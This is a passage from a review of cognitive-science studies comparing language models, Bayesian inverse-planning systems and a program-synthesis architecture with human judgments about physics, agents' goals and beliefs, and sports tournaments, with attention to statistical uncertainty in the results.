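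The same pattern appears with a later model, Qwen3-VL. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained a version with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It judged computer-generated towers with 94% accuracy after learning by trial and error and 97% after learning from labeled examples. On 100 photographs of real towers, it scored 60% and 59%, below the human average. With so few photographs, these scores have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the gap between the model and people is uncertain, but the drop from the computer-generated towers is far too large to be chance. None of the models in these two follow-up studies had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about what the largest commercial models of 2026 can do.

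In the 2025 follow-up, models trained to judge whether a tower was stable didn't learn to judge whether blocks would fall if someone removed one from a pyramid. Models trained on the pyramids didn't learn to judge towers either. A simulation can handle both tasks with the same physics, because a programmer only has to remove the block and run the scene again. But to work from a photograph, it first needs the blocks' sizes and positions, which Zhang and colleagues' pipeline never had to extract from an image.

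## Experiments on inferring other people's goals and beliefs

Inverse planning, which the rational meaning construction paper demonstrated with Bob and the campus restaurants, needs a planner, much as the blocks pipeline needed a physics engine. For each goal the person might have, the program uses the planner to check how well that goal explains the person's actions, and it favors the goals that explain them best. Three later studies led by Lance Ying compared the answers of such programs with people's, first on goals and then on beliefs and preferences.

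### A red key and three trophies

Imagine a gameshow in which a player, Alice, is trying to reach one of three trophies on an obstacle course. The gold and silver trophies are behind yellow doors, and the bronze trophy is behind a red door. Alice picks up a red key. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after this action:

```
P(goal | action)  is proportional to  P(goal) × P(action | goal)
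```

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before Alice does anything. P(action | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that she would act this way if she had that goal. Suppose the three priors are equal, and that a player picks up a key with probability 0.9 if it helps her reach her trophy and 0.05 if it doesn't. These numbers are only for illustration. The answer depends on the rules of the course:

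| Trophy | Likelihood if keys open doors of their own color | Posterior | Likelihood if keys open only doors of a different color | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (yellow door) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Silver (yellow door) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Bronze (red door) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Because the priors are equal, each trophy's posterior is its likelihood divided by the sum of the three likelihoods. Under the same-color rule, the posterior for bronze is 0.90/1.00, or 0.90. Under the different-color rule, it is 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03, and gold and silver are each at 0.90/1.85, or about 0.49. A reader who overlooked the word "different" would put bronze at 0.90 instead of 0.03, so the different-color rule is a good test of whether a system uses what it has just read.

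### Written gameshow stories

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) wrote 18 stories of this kind in four variants for *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*. In the generic variant, any key opens any door. Two other variants use the same-color and different-color rules. The spatial variant has no doors, and its stories describe where the trophies are and which way Alice walks.

The researchers recruited 46 people online. Each read seven stories and rated every trophy from 1 (definitely not Alice's goal) to 7 (definitely her goal), which gave 14 to 16 ratings per story. They excluded six people whose top choice differed from the majority's in at least five stories. This removes careless participants, but it can also remove people who consistently interpreted the stories differently, and it makes the averages easier to predict for any system that agrees with the majority.

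In NIPE, GPT-3.5 translates each story into code that describes the course, the rule for opening doors and what Alice did. Its prompt includes two or three other stories from the same game with their code. In simplified form, the sample code for the same-color rule is:

```
unlock(agent, key, door)
  possible if:  agent has key, door is locked,
                agent is next to door,
                and key and door have the same color
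  effect:       door is unlocked, and the key is used up
```

For the different-color stories, GPT-3.5's only task was to change the line about colors. The researchers wrote the rest of the game's rules, the program that generates maps, and the model of how Alice plans.

That model starts with a prior that favors nearby trophies, in proportion to one divided by the cost of the shortest route. For each step, it then calculates how probable the action is, given the goal:

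```
P(action | goal)  is proportional to  exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal

if she starts with that action)
```

The number β controls how reliably Alice chooses the best action. If her trophy is directly south, stepping in any other direction adds two steps to her journey, one out and one back. With β at 0, she picks a direction at random. She steps south 71% of the time with β at 1 and 95% of the time with β at 2.

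In one of the spatial stories, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, silver is three steps south and bronze is five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. The prior probability that she wants gold is 0.48, compared with 0.32 for silver and 0.19 for bronze. But each step south takes her farther from gold, and the fourth takes her past silver. With β at 1, she would take that fourth step 71% of the time if she wanted bronze, but only about 9% of the time if she wanted silver and could have picked it up. The posterior probability that she wants bronze is about 0.83. People also thought she wanted bronze, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both favored silver when they answered directly.

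To test direct judgment, the researchers gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the participants' instructions and the stories, with no worked examples, and averaged many answers per story. Across all the stories, NIPE's posteriors correlated with people's average ratings at r = 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. The studies in this section report r rather than R²; squaring these figures gives about 0.86, 0.44 and 0.01.

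GPT-4's results varied widely between the variants, which its overall score doesn't show. It matched people well on the generic and same-color stories and moderately well on the spatial ones, but its correlation with people on the different-color stories was close to zero. GPT-3.5 had almost no correlation with people on the spatial stories and a negative one on the different-color stories. NIPE correlated strongly with people on all four variants. There were only 18 stories, an average of four or five per variant, so the differences between variants are less certain than the overall gap.

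In one different-color story, gold and silver are behind a yellow door, bronze is behind a red one, and Alice picks up a yellow key. The instructions state that yellow keys can't open yellow doors. GPT-4 rated gold and silver at 6 and bronze at 1, and its explanation was that the yellow key would let Alice through the yellow door. This reverses the rule, though the ratings are consistent with the reversed version.

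GPT-3.5's results are the better evidence for dividing the work between a language model and a program. As a translator, it wrote a usable version of a rule that a closely related model did not follow when answering directly. The translator had some advantages, since its prompt contained sample code and the researchers discarded translations that failed their checks. Neither language model wrote out its reasoning before giving its ratings, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that doing so might have changed the results.

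### Sentences about what someone believes

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) studies beliefs using animated mazes from a game called Doors, Keys and Gems. The player wants one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be hidden in boxes. An observer has to work out which gem the player wants and where the player thinks the keys are. The researchers' system, LaBToM, estimates both together because each affects what the player does. For example, a player who walks past a box may think it is empty, or may not need the key inside.

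The researchers had 42 people watch the animations and write sentences about what the player believed at the start or when the animation stopped. They excluded eight writers and about a third of the remaining sentences, mainly for not following the instructions, which left 469 sentences. Examples include "The player believes box 1 may contain a blue key or a red key" and "The player did not know if box 2 contained a red key." Another 198 people then rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each maze had five sentences about current beliefs and five about initial ones. In each set of five, three were written about that maze's animation, and the researchers took the other two from different animations because they seemed implausible.

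LaBToM uses a small open language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, to turn each sentence into a formula. The formula compares the probability that the player gives to something with a threshold. In simplified notation:

```
"She thinks the key might be in box 2"
    →  her probability that the key is in box 2 is at least 0.20

"She thinks the key must be in box 2"
    →  her probability that the key is in box 2 is at least 0.95
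```

The language model chooses from a vocabulary of terms such as `believes`, `might`, `must` and `uncertain`, which the researchers designed to resemble English. The program then looks up each threshold, so the model doesn't write these numbers. The prompt contains 36 sample translations, and a grammar prevents the model from producing formulas with invalid syntax.

Unlike the rational meaning construction paper, this study measured how often the model translated sentences correctly. On 125 sentences, 91% of the formulas meant the same as the researchers' own translations with the grammar, and 69% did without it. When the model had to write the probability comparisons out directly, 42% did, even with a grammar. Both notations can express the same things, so translation accuracy depends heavily on which notation the model is asked to write.

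The rest of the program represents what the player might believe. It builds each possible starting belief by distributing three equal units of probability over the possible situations. With one key and three boxes, there are ten starting beliefs: three in which the player is certain of one box, six that give one box 2/3 and another 1/3, and one that gives each box 1/3. When the player looks into a box, the program rules out possibilities that don't match what is inside. A planner then calculates how probable each move is, given the player's goal and current belief.

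Finally, the program converts the posterior for each sentence into a rating. Some sentences are true of many possible beliefs and others of very few, so the program measures how much the player's behavior has changed the odds. If a sentence is true in 20% of cases before the player moves and 40% afterward, its odds have risen from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of about 2.7, which gives a rating of 0.73. A sentence whose odds don't change gets 0.50, however likely it was at the start.

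In one maze, the player starts by walking away from box 3. People and LaBToM both gave "The player believes that box 3 is empty" a rating above the midpoint. The player then finds box 2 empty and walks back toward box 3, and both ratings fell. They fell less for the claim that the player *initially* believed box 3 was empty, since that could still have been true. The table shows how closely each system matched people's average ratings over all the mazes:

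| System | All sentences (r) | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM without planning | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM with a player who knows where the keys are | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best version | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best version | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The best version of GPT-4o received images, a written account of the player's moves in relation to the boxes and doors, and human ratings of four other sentences about the same maze. With only images and a plain list of moves, GPT-4o scored 0.28. Adding the written account, without the human ratings, raised the score to 0.48, so GPT-4o seems to have had much of its difficulty in working out what was happening in the maze. LaBToM does not interpret images and works from a symbolic description of the maze. Even with the written account, GPT-4o often gave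 high ratings to sentences that people considered unlikely.

The two weakened versions of LaBToM are at least as informative, because both are explicit programs that perform Bayesian inference and both did worse than GPT-4o. The version in which the player always knows where the keys are is equivalent to the full model from *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, a 2024 paper by the same group. In that paper's experiment, it matched people's judgments much better than the alternatives tested. Despite exact inference, it failed on the new mazes because its world model could not represent a player who was wrong about where the keys were.

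LaBToM also had an advantage in the comparison with people. The researchers chose its thresholds and its value of β to maximize its correlation with the same human ratings they then used to judge it. The model's coarse beliefs limit how closely its ten thresholds can be fitted to those ratings. A starting belief can only give something a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the thresholds for "likely" (0.70) and "must" (0.95) both require certainty. This makes overfitting less of a concern, but it also means we can learn little from the results about where people draw the line between the two words.

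The researchers also ran a test that didn't use the human ratings. For each of the 469 sentences, most of which were not used in the fitting, they checked whether a system rated the sentence higher for the animation it described than for another animation of the same maze. LaBToM did so for 71% of sentences about current beliefs and 70% of those about initial beliefs, compared with 59% and 38% for GPT-4o. Ties counted as failures, and many of LaBToM's errors involved sentences that were plausible for both animations.

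### Building the agent and its surroundings from words and images

In NIPE and LaBToM, people wrote most of the world model. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, gave more of this work to a language model. Their system, LIRAS, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a relatively small model that accepts images. Gemini reads the instructions and writes the rules of the environment as code. It also fills in a description of the agent, including what it can see, its possible goals and how much effort its actions might take. Gemini then identifies the contents of each square in the images, and the program reconstructs the agent's moves. An inverse planning engine written by the researchers calculates the answers.

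The study used three families of tasks:

- **Food trucks (78 items).** A student walks around a campus looking for lunch and can't see every truck from every position. Observers judge which trucks the student likes and where the student thought they were.
- **Astronaut (47 items).** An astronaut crosses alien terrain to a space station and can pick up care packages on the way. Observers judge how costly each terrain is to cross and how valuable each package is. A long detour around one kind of terrain suggests that it is costly.
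- **Doors, Keys and Gems (110 items).** The basic version uses the same-color rule. In other versions, a door needs two keys, a key can be reused, or a key opens a door of a different color. A final version has two players who cooperate.

For the first two families, the researchers used published averages of people's judgments from earlier experiments. For the mazes, they recruited 20 people for each of the five versions. They compared LIRAS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. All three used chain of thought, and the researchers averaged three answers from each. They also tested an ablation, a version of the system with one component removed. In this version, Gemini built the same symbolic model as in LIRAS but gave the answer itself, without the inference engine. The table shows the correlations with people's average judgments.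 The last column gives the noise ceiling, which the researchers couldn't calculate from published averages alone.

| Task | LIRAS | LIRAS without inference engine | o3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 | −0.03 | 0.01 | – |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.23 | – |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.11 | – |
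| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 | −0.17 | 0.02 | – |
| Mazes: same color | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Mazes: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Mazes: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Mazes: different color | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Mazes: two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

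LIRAS matched people far better than Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did. Its lead over o3 was smaller, with an average of 0.77 compared with 0.63. o3 scored higher on three of the nine measures, though by small and uncertain margins, despite the abstract's claim that LIRAS outperforms leading models "across all domains". LIRAS's lead is clear on the two food-truck measures and the astronaut's rewards, where the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. On the five maze tasks, LIRAS averaged 0.76 and o3 averaged 0.72, and most of that difference comes from the reusable keys.

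o3 misjudged the effect of reusable keys in one maze, where a player walks up and then right, toward gem B and a blue key. Gem A is behind two blue doors. If each key works only once, a player who wanted gem A would have gone for the closer blue keys on the left, so people and LIRAS favored gem B. If keys are reusable, the key on the right opens both doors, and people and LIRAS rated A and B about equally likely. o3 did the opposite, rating the gems about equally likely when keys worked once and favoring B when they were reusable.

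The results were very different for the different-color rule. GPT-4's judgments had almost no correlation with people's in the written stories of 2023, and GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.11 on the maze version, but o3's was 0.79, about as high as the noise ceiling. The tasks aren't identical, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but o3's score shows that the earlier models' failure to apply an unusual rule wasn't a permanent limit of direct judgment. When the researchers asked o3 to justify its answers, they found factual errors and illogical steps even where its ratings resembled people's.

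In the ablation, Gemini had a complete symbolic description of the problem but no inference engine, a comparison the blocks experiment lacked. Gemini still did poorly, averaging 0.24, so for this model most of LIRAS's advantage came from the engine's calculations. The ablation removes both planning and Bayesian inference, so it doesn't show which contributed more. It also doesn't show whether a stronger model would need the engine, because the researchers didn't give the symbolic descriptions to o3.

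### How much the researchers supplied

The three systems left different amounts of work to people:

| | NIPE | LaBToM | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model writes | Layout of the course, rule for opening doors, Alice's observed actions | Formula for each sentence about beliefs | Rules of the environment, description of the agent, contents of each square |
| Researchers supply | Other rules, map generator, planning model | Symbolic mazes, vocabulary for beliefs, thresholds, planning and belief model | Inference engine, options for describing the agent, method for reading images |
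| Examples in the prompt | Two or three from the same game | 36 translations | A tutorial and one toy problem |

LIRAS is the most general of the three, since a single set of prompts handled every task. But those prompts already cover much of what the tasks require, including how to make some kinds of terrain harder to cross than others, describe objects hidden in containers and make two agents take turns. In one example, someone going home can pick up a flower or a pizza on the way, which has the same structure as the astronaut's trip to the space station. The toy problem uses balls and boxes rather than food trucks or gems, so Gemini couldn't just copy its code, but it didn't have to discover which features of a situation mattered.

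Gemini describes the agent by filling in a fixed set of entries for goals, costs, visibility, hidden objects and how rational the agent is. It can't describe the agent as forgetful or as following a habit, because there is no entry for either. The researchers also added the grid size and the list of possible actions to the instructions, but they gave the same additions to the models that answered directly. Ying and colleagues note that people often infer such rules without being told.

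Gemini also made mistakes. The researchers generated new code until the whole pipeline ran, which removed programs that crashed but not those that described the wrong situation. The high correlations suggest that such errors were uncommon on these tasks, where the instructions left little room for interpretation.

### Tasks that suit the planner

It is largely fair to object that inverse planning wins because the researchers chose tasks it was built to solve. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced Doors, Keys and Gems in the same 2020 paper as Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the inference method that LaBToM and LIRAS both extend. The food-truck and astronaut tasks also come from research on inverse planning, and Ying and colleagues note that hand-written models had already matched people's judgments in the existing experiments they used. All the environments consist of discrete objects and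 actions, which suit the programs' planning language.

Some instructions also encouraged participants to reason as the planner does. In a gameshow story, players lose points for picking up more keys than they need, and readers may assume that players will use every key they pick up, as an efficient planner would. People who follow these instructions will therefore tend to agree with NIPE, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they would assume such efficiency in ordinary life. The same problem arose in the ping-pong experiments, where participants learned in advance how often players were lazy.

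But the choice of tasks didn't guarantee the results. The language models received the same rules and could apply them correctly, as o3 often did. Two weakened versions of LaBToM lost to GPT-4o on mazes from the planner's own game. Participants, not researchers, wrote the sentences about beliefs, although the researchers asked them to write only about the boxes' contents. These details make it unlikely that a planner alone would have been enough to win.

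The objection is much stronger as a limit on how far the results extend. All three systems assume that people choose efficient actions apart from random slips, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that NIPE's model doesn't cover more systematic departures from rationality. But according to Zhi-Xuan's 2025 thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, an inverse planning method called Sequential Inverse Plan Search can handle mistakes that people make because they plan only part of the way ahead. None of the three comparisons tested whether a language model could recognize from a story that a person plans badly and write a program that takes this into account.

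## Experiments in which the system writes its own model of the situation

LIRAS can write the rules of an unfamiliar maze, but it has no way to describe a forgetful player. Hand-written models have the same limitation. The 2012 ping-pong program has variables for strength and laziness but none for illness, so it can't use the news that a player has a stomach virus. A programmer could add one, but the next story might mention a sleepless night or an old oar, and nobody can list in advance everything that might affect a match.

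Wong and colleagues took on this problem in 2025 with the model synthesis architecture (MSA), in which a language model writes a small world model for each new story. They also propose it as a theory of how people think. On this theory, people pick out the few things that seem to matter in a particular case, build a small model from them and reason within it, rather than using one large model of sports or of the world. The study tests whether the MSA's answers are closer to people's than the same language model's direct judgments are.

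### A small model in place of everything one knows

An ideal reasoner would answer a question in the light of everything they know, which takes far too much computation. Wong and colleagues describe the shortcut as two approximations:

```
P(A | τ, K)  ≈  P(A | τ, K′)  ≈  P(A | M)
```

Here τ (tau) is the story with its questions, A is the answers, and K is all of the reasoner's background knowledge. K′ is the part of K that matters for this story, and M is the small model built from K′. The reasoner can make a mistake in choosing K′ or in building M. For example, someone who reads about a sleepless night might leave fatigue out of K′, or might include it but build an M that treats it as a permanent loss of strength.

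Choosing K′ raises what philosophers call the frame problem, which is how a reasoner can find the facts that bear on a situation without checking every fact they know. Wong and colleagues use a language model for this step, since it has learned from a huge amount of text which things tend to be relevant to which others. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026), which builds on the MSA, calls a language model a natural choice because it both stores world knowledge and can program competently. The paper proposes that the system write its model in memo, a programming language for reasoning about other minds, when a question depends on what people think.

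### From a pulled muscle to a posterior

One of the study's stories describes a tug-of-war tournament and adds a comment written by a participant. Kay beat Avery in the first match but strained a shoulder muscle and couldn't pull as hard from then on. The language model is Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the same family as the one that translated sentences for LaBToM. At each stage, its prompt includes worked examples from other sports.

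The MSA first translates the story's observations and questions into code. In simplified notation, one translation of the comment about Kay is:

```
condition: pulled_muscle(Kay, match 1)
           and beats(Kay, Avery, match 1)
```

Both functions in this condition are placeholders that have not been defined yet. In the 2023 demonstrations, the world model was usually written first, and a translation could express only what the model already defined. Here the system starts with the sentences, which determine what the world model has to define.

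The translations vary from run to run. Another comment reported that Kay hadn't slept enough and could barely stay awake. One translation kept both facts, and another kept only the lack of sleep.

Next, Llama uses ordinary language to describe the background knowledge it needs. For Kay's story, it wrote that pulled muscles are rare, that they reduce an athlete's pull in later matches, and that stronger athletes are probably more likely to put in extra effort. It also lists which variables depend on which. For example, an athlete's pull depends on strength, effort and any earlier shoulder injury. The researchers call this list a conceptual dependency graph, and they added it because they found that the finished programs then followed the description more accurately. Llama produces eight versions of the description and list, scores them itself and keeps the one with the highest score.

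Llama then writes the program in WebPPL, the language that Zhang and colleagues used for the falling blocks. In simplified notation, the part about the injury is:

```
pulled_muscle(person, match) = flip(0.05)   # drawn once, then kept

pull(person, match) =
      strength(person)
    × (0.7 if the person pulled a muscle in an earlier match,
       otherwise 1)
    × effort(person, match)
```

Llama supplied both numbers, since the comment doesn't specify how common such injuries are or how much they weaken a player. In this program, a team's pull is the average of its members' pulls, so if Kay has a partner of equal strength who tries equally hard, the injury reduces the team's pull by 15%.

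The new variable allows any athlete to pull a muscle in any match, so after three matches about 14% of them have a shoulder injury that the story may never have mentioned. When a strong athlete loses, the program now includes a hidden injury as a possible explanation, along with low effort. The system could add this variable without anyone having foreseen injuries, but only because the comment mentioned them.

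In the last two steps, the MSA accepts the first program that runs and returns answers, then uses rejection sampling to compute the posterior. Rejection sampling is slow when a story includes rare events. If a story reports three match results, each an independent coin toss, one run in eight fits the story, so 1,000 usable samples take about 8,000 runs. If the story also includes an injury with a probability of 0.05, one run in 160 fits, and 500 samples take about 80,000 runs. The researchers collected 1,000 samples per program for most of their stories but 500 for those with comments.

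A program can pass the check and still describe the wrong situation. In Kay's program, the function that looks for earlier injuries is named `any_previous_time_inclusive`, which suggests that it also counts the current match. If so, the program weakens Kay in the match that Kay won, which makes the win look more impressive than it should.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested whether programs that run are also correct, using a set of games with known reference models. Of 134 valid programs written by language models, only 28 matched the reference exactly. Structural agreement averaged 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match, and the main error was extra structure that the reference lacked. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because a situation may have several reasonable formalizations. An everyday story is even more likely to have several, and it has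 no reference to compare with.

The MSA also needed help specific to Kay's story. At first it handled comments about the order of events poorly, such as one about an athlete who was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4. After the researchers added an example of a program with ordered events to the prompt, the MSA could use the idea in new stories. Llama generated the information that a pulled muscle is rare and weakens an athlete without help, but the method for making one match affect the next came from the researchers.

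### Three sports and three experiments

Wong and colleagues call their stories the "Model Olympics". In each of the three sports, a lasting trait and a changing one decide who wins. Tug-of-war and canoe racing combine strength with effort, but a canoe team's speed depends on the average of its members' speeds. In the biathlon, which combines skiing with rifle shooting, the changing trait is shooting accuracy. The researchers wrote a model of each sport by hand for comparison. The Bayesian tug-of-war has appeared in many publications, so Llama may have seen it in training. For that reason, the researchers included canoe racing, a task they had made up themselves.

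Each story reports the results of a short tournament. The researchers had 16 patterns of results, 12 from the original tug-of-war research and four new ones with an unexpected win or loss, and they drew six at random for each sport. In one tug-of-war story, four athletes play three matches in pairs:

- Peyton and Avery lose to Blake and Casey.
- Peyton and Blake lose to Avery and Casey.
- Peyton and Casey lose to Avery and Blake.

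Peyton loses all three matches, each with a different partner. A simplified model shows how strongly this suggests that Peyton is weak. Suppose each athlete is equally likely to be strong (2) or weak (1), everyone tries equally hard, the pair with the higher total wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Only six of the 16 possible combinations of strengths can produce these results. Peyton is strong in just one of them, where all four athletes are strong and Peyton's side loses three coin tosses. Given the results, the probability that Peyton is strong falls from 0.50 to 1/16, or about 0.06, while for each of the others it rises to 13/16, or about 0.81.

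Eight questions follow each story. Three are about how strong particular athletes are, three are about their effort or accuracy in a particular match, and the last two are about who would win a new match and by how much. In one of this story's new matches, Peyton and Avery face Blake and a newcomer, Gale. In the simplified model, Peyton's side wins with probability 5/16, or about 0.31. This answer comes from the same six combinations as the answers about strength, so it can't contradict them.

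The experiments differ in how much of the model the reasoner has to supply:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18, six per sport | 18, with the same patterns of results | Nine: five tug-of-war, four canoe racing |
| Participants | 78 | 80 | 20 |
| The story gives | The variables and how they combine | The variables, with little about how they combine | As in Experiment 2, plus a comment with a new detail |
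| The reasoner supplies | Numbers, such as how often athletes slack off | Numbers and relationships | Numbers, relationships and the effect of the new detail |

The appendix gives 76 participants for Experiment 1 rather than 78. In the first two experiments, each person judged two stories per sport. In the third, everyone judged all nine.

Even the detailed stories in Experiment 1 give no numbers for effort. In them, athletes usually row with "moderately high" effort and sometimes with much less.

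Experiment 2 gives the reasoner more freedom. A canoe story states only that the race result depends on rowing speed, which depends on strength and effort. In one run, Llama assumed that strong rowers rarely slack off, and its program gave low effort a probability of 0.05 for strong athletes, 0.8 for weak ones and 0.2 for everyone else. If a third of the athletes fall into each group, learning that someone slacked off raises the probability that they are weak from 0.33 to 0.76, before any race. If effort were independent of strength, that probability would stay at 0.33. Both assumptions are plausible, and the story doesn't favor either one.

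For Experiment 3, another 20 people acted as sports commentators and wrote details that would change their predictions. The researchers chose nine of these details, including that one athlete had an energy drink just before a match and that another was competing for only the second time. This is the strictest test of the MSA's purpose, because the details were not set in advance by the researchers or the worked examples. The hand-written models could not be tested because they had no variables for these details.

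The researchers ran the MSA ten times per story and treated each run as a simulated participant with a single model of the situation. They also had Llama answer directly, with and without chain of thought, but the prompts for these direct answers contained none of the MSA's worked examples.

### Results by sport and experiment

In all three experiments, the MSA's average answers correlated well with people's. These correlations were generally within the 95% range of those between two random halves of the participants. The MSA's answers were also about as close to people's, by Wasserstein distance, as the two halves' answers were to each other. The pattern was the same with total variation distance, which measures how much two distributions differ without considering how far apart the answers are.

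Where hand-written models were available, the MSA explained people's judgments about as well as those models did. In these experiments, it therefore lost little by not having an expert model the sport in question, although experts had written the examples for the other sports.

In Experiments 1 and 2, the MSA and the hand-written models often matched people's answers better than either version of direct judgment did, and the difference was clearer in canoe racing than in tug-of-war. In the biathlon, the symbolic models and direct judgment matched people about equally well.

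Wong and colleagues suggest that direct judgment did worse in canoe racing because Llama's training data probably included text about the tug-of-war but not about the canoe races. The two sports have nearly the same causal structure, so a system that understood one should handle the other. But the researchers drew the six patterns of results separately for each sport, so the canoe stories may have contained more of the tournaments on which direct judgment does poorly, such as those with an unexpected loss. Participants in Experiment 1 also all saw tug-of-war first, so practice or fatigue may have affected their answers differently for the two sports. Using the same six patterns for every sport would have made the memorization explanation much easier to test.

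For the biathlon, the researchers tentatively suggest that participants didn't know the sport, as many of them reported, while Llama did. The MSA and direct judgment would then share knowledge that people lacked, and so resemble each other more. Alternatively, the worked examples may have helped the MSA less. The examples for a canoe story included tug-of-war, which is almost the same problem, while those for a biathlon story included two sports that combine strength with effort and none that combines skiing with shooting. This second explanation would mean that the MSA's advantage depends on having a similar example to adapt.

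Comparing the first two experiments also suggests that the examples mattered. The MSA gave almost the same answers whether or not the story explained how the variables combine. The R² between its average answers in the two experiments was at least 0.99 for questions about strength, at least 0.95 for predictions, and between 0.76 and 0.92 for questions about effort or accuracy. People's answers in the two experiments were also highly correlated, but less so than the MSA's, especially for canoe racing. People seem to have filled the gaps in the canoe stories in their own ways, while the MSA filled them with much the same details that the fuller stories gave.

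The MSA had its largest lead in Experiment 3, where its answers were substantially closer to people's than those of either direct version. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that direct judgment has more trouble as stories become less familiar. The result is important because a fixed program can't do this task at all. But the comments weren't the only change from Experiment 2. The participants in Experiment 3 came from a pilot study that used different patterns of results, including some one-on-one matches, and asked how strong athletes were instead of how they would rank among 100 others. A more direct test would check whether the MSA's lead on the same nine stories grows when the comments are added.

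### How certain the differences are

The researchers describe their human data as "relatively noisy", and the confidence intervals for both human agreement and model fit are wide. In Experiment 1, participants spent about two and a quarter minutes on each story and made 40 clicks (five per question), or one click about every three and a half seconds. They also disagreed so much about a fourth sport, synchronized diving, that the researchers dropped it. Weak agreement among participants widens the human range that a system has to fall within.

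Each measure of fit also uses few questions, because Wong and colleagues calculated it separately for each sport and type of question. In the first two experiments, each sport has 18 questions about strength, 18 about effort or accuracy, and 12 predictions. Canoe racing in Experiment 3 has only eight predictions, from four stories. If a system had an R² of 0.64 over eight independent questions, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.93. Questions about the same story aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

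The error bars for the Wasserstein distances come from resampling the human answers many times, so they show how much the result might change with other participants, but not with other stories. With nine stories, much of the difference in Experiment 3 could come from two or three on which direct judgment does especially badly.

It is more certain that the MSA outperformed direct judgment than by how much. It did better with both detailed and vague stories, on two kinds of measure, and whether or not direct judgment used chain of thought. But the first two experiments shared their patterns of results, so they aren't fully independent tests. The claim that the MSA's lead grows with novelty is much weaker, because it depends on comparing a handful of canoe and tug-of-war stories across experiments that differed in other ways.

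Replicating the study would help, but the researchers withheld the exact stories to keep them out of language models' training data while they prepared an extended version. They presented the work at a cognitive science conference and a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. In July 2026, Gerstenberg's Stanford lab still listed Wong and colleagues' paper only as a preprint on its publication page.

### Overreacting to one surprising result

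Wong and colleagues also looked for patterns in the errors of direct judgment and noticed that a surprising result sometimes shifted Llama's answers so strongly that they pointed in the opposite direction from people's.

In one canoe story, pairs that include athlete A mostly beat pairs that include athlete C, but A's side loses the fourth race. People concluded that C was weaker than average, but Llama rated C as particularly strong and predicted that C's team would beat A's in a new race. It made this error whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first (chain of thought).

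The tug-of-war program worked out by hand earlier shows how a probabilistic program handles such a result. Suppose A beats C in four one-on-one matches. The probability that C is strong falls from 0.50 to 0.08. If C then wins a fifth match, that probability rises to 0.25, which is a big change for one result but still leaves C probably weak. In the program, A's effort explains much of the surprise. The probability that A was lazy in the match C won is 0.72, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary match. A reasoner who ignored effort would have to explain the loss entirely by strength or luck.

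The second example comes from the biathlon. Athletes Q and L beat a team with N in every round but the second of five. When judging directly, Llama assigned more probability than people did to Q and L both being weak, and tended to predict that N would win next time. The surprising result came early, so the error wasn't just from giving too much weight to the latest result. Some questions were about effort or accuracy in that surprising round, which may have contributed to the error, but people saw the same questions and didn't make it.

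These examples are useful because they show a specific kind of error, which a correlation can't do. They also suggest that matching people's answers and reasoning well go together here, since people's answers agree with the Bayesian ones. But the researchers chose the two stories to illustrate a pattern from what they call a "cursory" analysis, and they don't estimate how often direct judgment overreacts. The MSA has a different fault. Its posteriors are often smoother and less certain than people's answers.

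### Why the programs might fit people better

As their main explanation, the researchers suggest that language models are relatively good at recalling what matters in a situation but worse at combining it into a coherent picture. People's answers to the eight questions should fit together if they come from a single mental model. The MSA's answers fit together automatically because they all come from the same set of simulated tournaments. A language model judging directly can rate an athlete as weak and then pick that athlete's team to win, even though its earlier answers are part of its input.

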